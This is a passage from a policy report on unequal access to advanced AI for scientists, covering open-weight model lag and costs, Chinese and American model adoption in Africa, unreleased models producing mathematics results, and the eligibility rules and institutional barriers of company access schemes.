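If Kimi K3.1 Pro were as good at science as its general score suggests, it would complete about half of these tasks, compared with three quarters for Fable 5.2. That is a bigger disadvantage than "three months behind" suggests. The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction, because two models can match on a general index while one is much worse at chemistry.

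The lag has been longer in computer security, the one restricted subject where someone has measured it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. All these figures leave out unreleased models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between an excluded scientist and an AI company's own staff is probably wider.

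Whether an open-weight model is the best substitute depends on how access is restricted. Biologists whom Fable refuses can usually use Claude Opus instead, and Opus 5.5 scored slightly above the estimate for Kimi, an open-weight model. An open-weight model becomes more useful when Opus also refuses, or when a government cuts off a whole country. It has no classifier run by its developer, but the developer may have trained it to refuse some questions or left hazardous data out of its training, so it may not help a virologist much either.

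### What it takes to run one

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. A description of Ergo linked from Raschka's page lists 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), of which 55 billion are active at a time. Activating only some of them reduces the computation for each word, but the computer still has to hold them all in memory. They take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each, or 550 gigabytes at half a byte, which loses some accuracy. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Four chips could hold the half-byte version with almost no room left for the user's text, so a laboratory would want a server with eight.

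Suppose such a server costs $350,000, lasts four years and uses 10 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would then cost about $100,000 a year, not counting staff, cooling or repairs. The same money would buy about 6 billion tokens of Fable 5.2 at its list price, or about 17 million a day, assuming three input tokens for each output token. A group of ten people who ask questions and edit papers would use far less, so it would waste money by owning a server. A university that shared the server among many departments, or ran AI agents on it around the clock, might save money.

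Most laboratories that want a strong open-weight model would do better to rent it from a hosting company. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A scientist who rents a model needs a payment card and an internet connection, and the host can refuse customers just as Anthropic can. But several companies can host the same weights, so a scientist refused by one may be able to rent from another.

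Small models avoid most of these costs. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A model of that size can do a narrow job well, but it cannot plan experiments. The open-weight models that a poor laboratory can run on its own equipment are therefore much weaker than those used in comparisons with closed models.

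Owning a copy has other advantages for research. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a foreign company. Scientists can repeat an analysis years later with the same model, which they can't do with an online model once the company has retired it. A copy on a university's disk would also keep working through an order like the one of 12 June.

### Which models African developers choose

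In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Munga (2026) argues that African developers choose a model for practical reasons: whether they can afford, access and adapt it. Many have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which they can modify and run without paying a fee for each use. With a closed model, the provider decides how much a customer may change.

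Developers have published more than 150,000 adapted versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 83,000 of Google's models, according to figures Munga cites from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. These counts are worldwide and include trivial adaptations, so they do not measure how many Africans use either family. But they suggest that someone starting a new project with Qwen will find plenty of examples to copy.

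Her best evidence is a single case from Uganda. The developer of Sunflower, a multilingual language model, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train and needed less computing power to run. They could also fit on a phone and be trained to handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. None of these advantages depended on which country led in AI or required the strongest model available.

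American companies supply other tools that developers in the region can build on. According to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026), Google has worked with African universities to publish WAXAL, a speech dataset, and Meta's translation project covers more than 50 African languages. Munga thinks developers would choose American models more often if American companies offered competitive open ones. The release of Ergo in December will only partly test this, because few African developers have the computers to run a model of that size.

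Much less is known about scientists. The people in Munga's examples build products, and a chemist needs different things from a developer making a translation app for phones. But scientists everywhere tend to adopt models far smaller than the largest available, and many in Africa share the developers' problems with fees, connections and computers. Restricting the most advanced models may make little difference to them at present. It matters more to the few well-equipped groups on the continent that compete with laboratories in Europe or America, including some of the virologists who would most want a restricted model.

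### China's offer and the dependence it may create

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation that Beijing was setting up. Stan reported that China was also offering developing countries cheap or free models. The timing made the offer more appealing, since scientists abroad had just seen an American model become unavailable overnight.

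The offer has modest immediate value for scientists, because anyone could already download Qwen or Kimi without the new organisation. Free computing power, training and help with installation would add far more, especially for universities that cannot run a large model themselves.

How users get a model partly determines how dependent they become on its developer. If a laboratory in Lusaka downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can take it back. If the laboratory uses Moonshot's online service instead, the company can read its prompts and cut it off at any time, as an American company could. A poor university may find free online access easier to accept than a downloaded model, but harder to stop using.

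Even a laboratory that has its own copy of a model depends on developers to release the next one. A three-month lag behind closed models would grow if developers stopped publishing weights, and they have commercial reasons to stop once they have gained customers. Mozilla's September ranking of models includes a category for those whose developers had promised weights but not released them. Users cannot easily continue the work themselves either. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so scientists can run and adapt these models but could not rebuild them.

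US chip policy could also restrict access to open-weight models. The bureau says the November rule will make it harder for companies in China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. If it does, Chinese open-weight models may fall further behind, and so would the scientists in Kampala or Dhaka who rely on them, even though the rule does not name their countries or universities.

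*The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* describes how African governments have worked with both suppliers in agriculture, combining technical ideas from US start-ups with Chinese infrastructure and training. It warns that competition between the two powers also exposes poorer countries to exploitation of their workers and data. In the opinion piece *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed. Access to free weights does not solve that problem, though a choice between two suppliers gives governments some bargaining power.

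*Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as a way to achieve long-term independence. Sunflower's developer in Uganda had a limited form of this independence, because it could switch from a Chinese base model to an American one when its needs changed. Switzerland has a more complete form, since a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. Few poor countries could afford to do that alone, but a regional group might. It could prioritize languages and diseases that commercial developers neglect, although its model would probably be well behind the frontier.

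### Access that nobody can withdraw

Open weights are valuable to excluded scientists because they can download them without anyone's approval. Mariam, the hypothetical Lassa virologist, can get a model even if she has no biosafety committee, recognised email address or sponsor. Someone planning an attack can also download the model and then remove its safeguards.

A developer also cannot correct a mistake in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new classifier after the June shutdown, every user got it at once. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a safer version, but the people who most wanted the old one would keep it.

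Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models with similar abilities are already widely available, so releasing an open one adds little danger. In Anthropic's June tests, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 at finding certain software flaws, which supports the argument for that ability. The argument is weaker for abilities that no public model has yet, or that a company offers only to vetted users, because an open release would give unvetted people those abilities for the first time.

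If open-weight models keep following closed ones by three to seven months, restricting access to closed models mostly delays access to their capabilities, for honest and dishonest users alike. The delay can be very useful in computer security, because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. It is less useful in biology, where half a year is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. The delay most harms scientists without access when they are competing with others who have it, and it recurs with every new model.

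A delay would be easier to plan around if everyone knew its length in advance. In 2025 the bureau hoped that spreading advanced models in stages would give people time to understand and prepare for each generation's risks. Developers could apply the same idea to open releases by publishing weights after a fixed period of testing and withholding hazardous biological data for longer. Excluded scientists would get access later, but without vetting. This would work only if developers in both China and the United States agreed to it, since a single early release would end the delay for everyone.

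Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from releasing models like Ergo, leaving scientists abroad with fewer alternatives to Chinese models. It could not have erased the copies of open-weight models already on computers around the world, or stopped Chinese companies from releasing more.

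## Mathematics with models that only their makers can run

When a company refuses a scientist access to its model, the scientist can often use an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Unreleased models restrict access more, because outsiders cannot buy or download them and usually have no programme to apply to. In autumn 2026, AI companies used such models to settle many open problems in mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory or patients, so a mathematician in Dakar with the same model could probably have produced many of the same results.

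### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model, which fall into 372 families of results.

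OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Directing the model therefore consisted mostly of choosing the problem, which OpenAI did. Outside mathematicians came in later, to advise on how to publish the results. OpenAI had approached several of them about an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid, and it has no power over any company's decisions.

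Lack of access to the model, rather than lack of money, kept others from doing this first. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription that costs $200 a month. Most attempts failed, and if the failures took as long as the successes, each family of results used about 32 hours. Many mathematics departments could pay for that.

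OpenAI had done something similar in early August, when it announced ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The company released Astra about five weeks later, the same week Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026).

A five-week delay matters more in mathematics than in most sciences, where a single experiment can take longer than that. OpenAI's newer model solved its first hundred problems within 24 days of the start of training. Credit for a proof usually goes to whoever finds it first, so a mathematician who gets the model later can use it on other problems but has usually lost the chance to get credit for those already solved.

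### Why OpenAI withheld the model

In September OpenAI wrote that responsible deployment was important beyond mathematics because the model's abilities could have a wide range of applications. In October it said only that it was "working to responsibly release the model". It did not identify a danger in either statement, so "responsibly" could refer to misuse, to tests that OpenAI had not finished, or to the effect on mathematicians.

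Ordinary product development may explain much of the delay. The model was less than six weeks old when OpenAI published the manuscripts, and companies do not release a model as soon as it can prove theorems. The restriction excluded outsiders as completely as the limits on biology, but if OpenAI was still testing the model, the main purpose was not to prevent misuse.

OpenAI said it tested the model on mathematics in private because such evaluations help it build better tools for scientists. It could have tested the model on problems that mathematicians had already solved, though a model may have seen those solutions in training. Open problems avoid this difficulty, but they also attract far more publicity, and AGMAI urged companies not to use mathematical results as marketing.

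### Two computer scientists and an internal Claude model

Anthropic's internal models have made discoveries too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presented faster methods for two classic problems. One, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one about *n*^1.9992. The other, APSP, is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The new method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

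The gains are tiny and probably have no practical use yet. But nobody had lowered either exponent at all for decades, and researchers had assumed that doing so was impossible when they argued that many other problems were hard.

An internal Claude model discovered the main algorithm. Josh Alman of Columbia and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT then received the result, simplified and strengthened it, and worked out its consequences for other problems. They had earlier tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, without success. During the project they also used Claude to generate slightly faster versions, which they left out of the paper because they were much more complicated. They therefore had some influence over Claude's work, but only after it had answered the central question.

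A company that wants experts to judge a result will turn to leading specialists, many of whom work at famous universities. The members of AGMAI come from Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and similar places. Neither rich nor poor universities can use an unreleased model, but invitations can change the gap between them, because the people invited learn of a result early and sometimes get a major paper out of it. These examples are too few to establish a pattern, and the best specialist on a narrow enough problem may well work somewhere obscure.

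### A counterexample found with a public model

The best-known AI result of the summer came from a publicly available model. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. Fable 5 had been back on public sale since 1 July.

The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. In particular, no two points can land in the same place. Alpöge's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

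1. (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this by hand, and Alpöge posted links to a free online calculator that does the check.

Hammersley's example of a researcher with privileged access is Alpöge, who has a doctorate in mathematics and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. But this discovery is poor evidence that such access matters, because anyone who could afford the usage credits could have put the same question to the same model. Alpöge may have had better tools for working with the model or a larger usage allowance, and he had the training to know what to ask. A mathematician in Dakar with the same training could have made the same discovery, given a payment card and some luck.

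### What mathematicians have asked for

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The group fears "a two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of everyone else. According to Capucci (2026), who welcomed the advice, one of its points is that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

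AGMAI wants companies that carry on anyway to publish each result with the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants them to say how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. A mathematician without the model could then at least judge whether a similar problem is worth attempting by hand. OpenAI met part of this request in October, when it published the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing used, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

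Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration they signed on 11 September. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because the real goal is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. Equal access would not answer this objection, since a thousand universities racing through the same list of problems could do the same harm. The objection is still relevant to who sets the agenda, because a company looking for a benchmark will prefer famous problems with clear answers.

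Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to the declaration. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, is more hostile to the companies and thinks they aim to privatise all scientific inquiry and sell it back by subscription. OpenAI's decision to publish hundreds of results for free does not fit that description very well, although a company can give away proofs and still keep the models that produce them to itself.

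### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, asked graduate students and postdocs in mathematics how AI was affecting them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published on 29 October 2026, covers 268 respondents from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its manuscripts on 6 October, so the survey mostly reflects their views after a summer of AI results but before the largest batch.

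The table combines figures from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

| Subject | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% | 9% |
| Chance of getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76.3% | 6.9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
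| Feelings about using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would use AI to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof.

The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians feel they are competing with AI. Participation was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large margins. Respondents were describing what they expect, and most of them may still stay.

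The survey results reveal much less about unequal access. Most respondents were at American universities, which are better equipped than most, and the main questions asked about AI in general, without separating public models from unreleased ones. A model that everyone has can discourage a student just as much. Wider access would, for example, create more visitors like the one with the proof. Giving every mathematician the best model would make competition fairer, but might also make it more intense.

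According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than 60 percent of the respondents who used AI in research paid for it themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents, or some 45 people, spent $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, often from a student stipend. These subscribers still could not use the model behind the October manuscripts.

Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician who works in Vienna on a temporary scholarship and has no professional AI account, proposes in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that every mathematical paper list the resources its author had. Hiring committees could then take those resources into account, and researchers could use this better evidence to compare the output of people with and without access to the strongest models.

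### Free proofs and the choice of questions

Companies can reply that outsiders lose little, since the results are free. Anyone can read OpenAI's manuscripts without the subscription that many journals require. By the Xena Project's count in November, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, so readers of those don't have to trust OpenAI or know anyone who works there. In some cases outsiders have simplified an AI's proof within days. New results also raise new questions that mathematicians anywhere can work on. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that nobody now knows whether a computer can find three points on a line faster than the textbook method.

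This reply is strong for results like the Jacobian counterexample, which fits on a few lines, but weaker for a proof that nobody understands. In November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had spent about six weeks on a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also settles the original hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about prime numbers. A computer has checked every line, so the proof is correct, but it runs to about 17 million lines of code, and DeepTech reported that people had not yet worked out the ideas in it. Doing so will take time, expertise and probably more AI, and well-funded departments have more of all three.

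The companies also leave part of the checking to others. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no computer-checkable version, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. AGMAI wants companies to pay for the work of understanding their results, through existing non-profit bodies that would decide who gets the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes. How much this helps less-resourced institutions will depend on whom the organisers invite.

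Even when a proof is clear and free, someone else chose the question. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and a mathematician whose problem was not among them got nothing directly from its three hours of computing. A company is unlikely to include a question that matters to forty specialists, or to one engineer in Accra. A mathematician whose problem is on the list may lose a thesis topic. DeepTech describes an Italian who had studied the Riemann hypothesis independently for nearly 12 years and rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time as Alpöge's announcement.

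Some mathematicians think the choice of questions will matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who proved something first and more about judgment, vision and explanation. If universities hired on that basis, being a few weeks behind a company would put a mathematician at less of a disadvantage. But judgment about what to ask improves with practice, and the people who can put hundreds of questions to the strongest model get the most practice.

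An anonymous American mathematician sees an opportunity in the same change, arguing in the Proofs and Prompts essay *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026) that mathematics already distributes opportunities very unequally and that AI might help to challenge this. A student without a famous supervisor could discuss ideas with a public model at any hour. This benefit depends on public access to a good model. If companies release their best models after a few weeks, the benefit is only slightly delayed, but it would shrink if the delays grew long.

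Companies could also let outside mathematicians help choose the questions a model works on, without releasing the model. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends that the mathematical community guide its partnerships with AI companies. One way to do this would be an open call for problems, with a committee of mathematicians to select them and the company's staff to run the model on them. At about three hours of computing per result, OpenAI could try thousands of problems. A lecturer in Dakar could get an answer to her own question, and because OpenAI would keep control of the model, the arrangement would not add any danger from wider use.

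## Free and discounted access for scientists, and the barriers that remain

Many of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey paid for AI themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer scientists free or discounted access to their general models, usually for a year. The companies choose most recipients by job title and institution. A free account is of limited use if a scientist's university forbids it or their internet connection keeps failing.

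### What the companies offer

The table gives the terms for new applicants in late November 2026.

| Scheme | What recipients get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Free standard seats, or premium seats at $15 a month, for 12 months | Heads of research groups at accredited universities and non-profit research institutes |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any researcher |
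| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three free Plus subscriptions for up to 12 months | Research faculty and postdocs at eligible academic institutions |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months | Researchers at academic, research or non-profit organisations who study AI's risks or social effects |

Anthropic's seats are for whole research groups. The principal investigator, who leads the group, applies and can then fill up to 25 seats. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists the usual price as $20 a month for a standard seat and $100 for a premium one, which allows five times as much use. A group with 25 premium seats would pay $4,500 for the year instead of $30,000.

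It is unclear how many people the offer will reach. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists — Promotional Offer Terms and Conditions* (2026) limits the prices to "an initial group of 10,000 Scientists". Anthropic's August announcement described these places as 10,000 seats, enough for 400 groups of 25. If the cap counts only principal investigators, the offer could reach 250,000 people in groups of the same size. Anthropic intends to extend the plan well beyond the first 10,000.

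Groups that need more use of the models than a seat includes can apply for project credits. Anthropic started this programme, AI for Science, in May 2025 with a focus on biology, and at first gave successful applicants up to $20,000 for six months. In August 2026 it raised the maximum to $50,000 per project and invited more applications from other sciences. At Fable 5.2's list price, $50,000 buys about 3 billion tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token. Subsidised biologists and chemists still faced the same biology restrictions as paying customers.

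By October the programme had supported hundreds of projects. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) presented 20 partner organisations "from around the world", including science funders and learned societies. They could help Anthropic find good scientists it has never heard of. But funders know their own grantees best, so this works only if they support people at little-known institutions.

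If the cap counts seats, Anthropic's offer to the world's scientists is much smaller than its commitment to a single American programme. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a commitment of $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year, to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. By comparison, 10,000 standard seats are worth $2.4 million a year at list prices, and the discount on 10,000 premium seats comes to about $10 million. Anthropic has also promised $200 million over four years in a partnership with the Gates Foundation, but this covers education and economic mobility as well as health and the life sciences.

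OpenAI launched its academic plan in July 2026 with places for 10,000 researchers and intended to expand it to 100,000 through 2027. OpenAI estimates that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, so 100,000 places would cover less than 8 percent of a group that size.

Early recipients got more than later ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the original offer was roughly equal to a year of ChatGPT Pro, and each researcher could invite four colleagues from the same institution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* states that grants approved after 16 November provide seats on Plus, a cheaper subscription, for the researcher and up to two collaborators. Earlier awards keep their original terms. The first places went to researchers at institutions such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton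 and the École normale supérieure in Paris.

Lower usage limits would matter most to scientists who hand whole analyses to the model. In OpenAI's data, nearly 7 percent of requests from the heaviest academic users in each field were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5 percent of requests from their peers. Scientists who mainly want help with a paragraph or a short script may not notice the difference between Plus and Pro.

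OpenAI's older grant programme is the one most clearly aimed at researchers without money, as OpenAI says it is especially interested in those with "limited financial and institutional resources". But the maximum grant is one fiftieth of Anthropic's, and the programme covers only topics such as AI safety, fairness and misuse, so a chemist with no budget cannot use it for chemistry.

Neither company appears to have published a breakdown of recipients by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these places have gone to scientists in poor countries or to small institutions in rich ones.

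### Who qualifies

Doctoral students cannot apply for free seats from Anthropic or OpenAI themselves. Under Anthropic's plan, a student gets a seat if the head of the group applies, passes verification and adds the student to the account. The plan includes 25 free seats, so most group heads have little reason to leave anyone out. OpenAI offers fewer, so a professor with a group of ten has to leave seven people without a seat. Postdocs can apply to OpenAI themselves, which helps those whose supervisors aren't interested in AI.

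Students' access also depends on their supervisor's field. Anthropic's plan covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and "related fields", and OpenAI's list is similar. Neither mentions the social sciences or the humanities. Yet those fields had some of the largest increases in output associated with AI in an analysis of 2.1 million preprints cited by Castellacci and colleagues.

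Independent researchers are not eligible for the free seats. They can apply for Anthropic's project credits, which the company opened to "any researcher" in August. Under the earlier rules, applicants had to belong to a research institution and were judged on their team's credentials in both its subject and AI. If reviewers still give credentials much weight, independent researchers, such as retired physicists, may rarely receive credits even though they can now apply.

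Small organisations' eligibility for discounts and grants depends on their legal form. Anthropic offers discounted seats to non-profit research institutes but not to companies, including contract research firms, so a two-person start-up pays the same as a drug company. Non-profits that do research themselves can apply for OpenAI's $1,000 grants, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

In July, OpenAI's academic plan was limited to recognised, degree-granting colleges and universities with "a high level of research activity". That would exclude a college that mainly teaches, or a national virus institute that awards no degrees. The Institute for Advanced Study awards no degrees either, yet its researchers were among the first to get access. OpenAI may have made a separate arrangement with it, and such arrangements are easier for famous institutes to get.

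OpenAI also requires applicants to have published research in the past three years and to sign in with the institutional email address on their application. Mariam, the hypothetical Lassa virologist whose university has no email system, would meet the publication requirement but could not sign in. She also could not join as a collaborator, because OpenAI requires an institutional address for every collaborator.

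Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since places are limited and an institutional affiliation is easy to check. But the rules do not protect anyone from a dangerous model, because anyone in a supported country can buy the same subscription. If a company wrongly admits someone to a discount scheme, it loses a little revenue. It could therefore accept weaker evidence, such as a publication record or a letter from a colleague, than it does when it vets biologists.

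Country rules also apply to the subsidised schemes. Anthropic offers its seats only where it offers the plan, and its *What is the External Researcher Access Program* states the same rule for a separate scheme that gives researchers credits. OpenAI warns that it may block accounts used outside its supported countries. Its list includes some very poor countries, such as Afghanistan and Bangladesh, so poverty alone does not exclude a country.

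When Anthropic launched AI for Science in 2025, it also excluded some applicants by nationality. VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program* reported that citizens of Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Syria and some other countries could not register, whereas The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* described those excluded as applicants from those countries. An Iranian postdoc in Toronto would be ineligible under a rule about citizenship but not under one about location. Anthropic's newer phrase, "any researcher", would help her only if the company has dropped the exclusion.

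Even a free Claude seat requires a valid payment method. In a country where few scientists have a bank card that foreign companies accept, this requirement can prevent a research group from getting one.

### When a university has not given permission

A scientist can win free access to AI and still lack their institution's permission to use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls this the authorisation gap and defines it as the distance between an award of AI access and the institution's authorisation of the intended research. The company provides the account, but the university decides which tools staff may use, with which data, and whether students may take part.

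Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, first expected the schemes' rules to contain hidden conditions, meaning steps that applicants could not complete without their institution. She collected the public terms of 15 schemes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria, including all four in the table above. She then had an AI model help classify each scheme in two separate passes, using the same written rules.

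Her expectation was wrong. Both passes found only three hidden conditions across the ten schemes, and nine schemes stated their eligibility rules openly. The terms were much less clear about what happens after an award:

- Six schemes did not state how long access lasts.
- Seven reported no measure of how much recipients used the access or what they achieved with it.
- Between five and seven did not say who is responsible for how the group uses it.
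- Eight or nine did not set out a clear route from award to use that avoided further action by the institution.

The last figure is the least reliable because it includes schemes whose terms were merely unclear, and the two passes classified only five of the ten schemes the same way. It does not mean that recipients of eight or nine schemes actually faced a barrier.

Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace on a team plan for scientists, but her case study describes a university whose policy tells staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with published papers, public datasets and other unrestricted information. The IT system created a ticket automatically, but eighteen days later nobody had asked for documents, named a person responsible or made a decision. She still had no reply when she published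 the case study.

The 18-day wait uses up time on a 12-month award. Anthropic may withdraw seats that a group has not used for 90 days, so a scientist who obeyed a policy like this one and waited three months for an answer could lose the award without ever using it. Eighteen days is not a long wait by university standards, however, and a single case, reported by the scientist involved, cannot show how common the problem is.

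Uncertainty about what is allowed is widespread. Castellacci and colleagues cite a survey of 6,215 researchers in which 70 percent named legal uncertainty as the main barrier to adopting AI. Legal uncertainty includes questions about copyright and privacy as well as unanswered questions to an IT department, but all of them leave a cautious researcher waiting for someone to approve the work.

Lavinda argues that equal awards can lead to unequal use. A university with an AI contract, a security review and a named person in charge can approve a new award routinely. OpenAI's scheme makes this even easier for universities that already buy ChatGPT Edu, its education product, because it sets up free places through their existing workspace. At a university without these arrangements, the first scientist to win an award has to find out who can approve it.

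Approval could instead be faster at poorer institutions. A small college may have no AI policy, so its scientists can start using a tool the same day, and a single IT manager may decide on a request faster than a university's vendor committee. Nobody has compared approval times at rich and poor institutions.

The companies could collect most of the missing evidence themselves. Lavinda suggests that they report how many awards are used, how soon recipients first use them, and whether the work is still active after, say, 90 days. She also wants universities to publish who makes the decision, what evidence that person needs, and how long an answer should take. The University of Maryland already lists separate routes for individual, purchased and centrally managed Claude accounts, and says where it offers no central support.

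### What a free seat does not cover

Both companies' free seats expire within a year. After that, ten standard Claude seats at the usual price would cost a group $2,400 a year, and ten premium seats $12,000. A laboratory with a budget of $1 million could easily cover either. One with a budget of $10,000 would spend about a quarter of it on standard seats and could not afford the premium ones. If it had built its analyses around Claude, losing the seats could leave it worse off than if it had never had them.

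Some scientists can then turn to a second subsidy. The ten schemes in Lavinda's study include Claude credits from the University of Toronto, cloud credits from Stanford, a shared programme in Connecticut and computing time from a US government pilot. All four are in North America. Her sample was mostly American, so other regions may have similar schemes, but a university needs its own money to run one.

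**Computing power.** According to Castellacci and colleagues, a few high-income countries, and even fewer companies within them, hold most of the data, computing power and model weights behind generative AI. How much this matters depends on the work. A scientist who chats with a hosted model uses the company's computers and needs only a cheap laptop. Someone who simulates materials or trains a specialised model has to buy or rent processors, and running a strong open-weight model locally is also expensive. Anthropic advertises that Claude can spread an analysis over hundreds of graphics processors, but the discount covers only the seat fee.

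Scientists are moving towards hosted models. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists' adoption of closed models is growing by 336 percent a year, against 20 percent for open-weight ones. If that continues, everyday AI use will depend less on owning computers and more on a company's prices, the payment methods it accepts and the countries it serves.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers in many places cannot count on electricity or internet access. Exchanging text with a model uses very little data, so a slow connection is tolerable for editing a paper or debugging a script. But uploading 50 gigabytes of genetic sequences at 5 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, even if the power stays on throughout, compared with 13 minutes at 500 megabits per second. So a poorly connected laboratory can get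 most of the benefit of AI for writing but much less for analyzing large datasets.

Authors who did not grow up with English have long paid for proofreading or had papers rejected for their prose. AI removes this disadvantage by correcting manuscripts for almost nothing. But most systems still work best in English, so a researcher who interviews farmers in Hausa or analyses old Amharic medical records gets less help with the research than with the English article about it.

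Disclosure rules may offset some of the gain. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped with it. In medicine, only 1.5 percent of manuscripts disclose such help. An author who relies on AI for English and discloses it may therefore face a penalty that a native speaker who doesn't need the help avoids.

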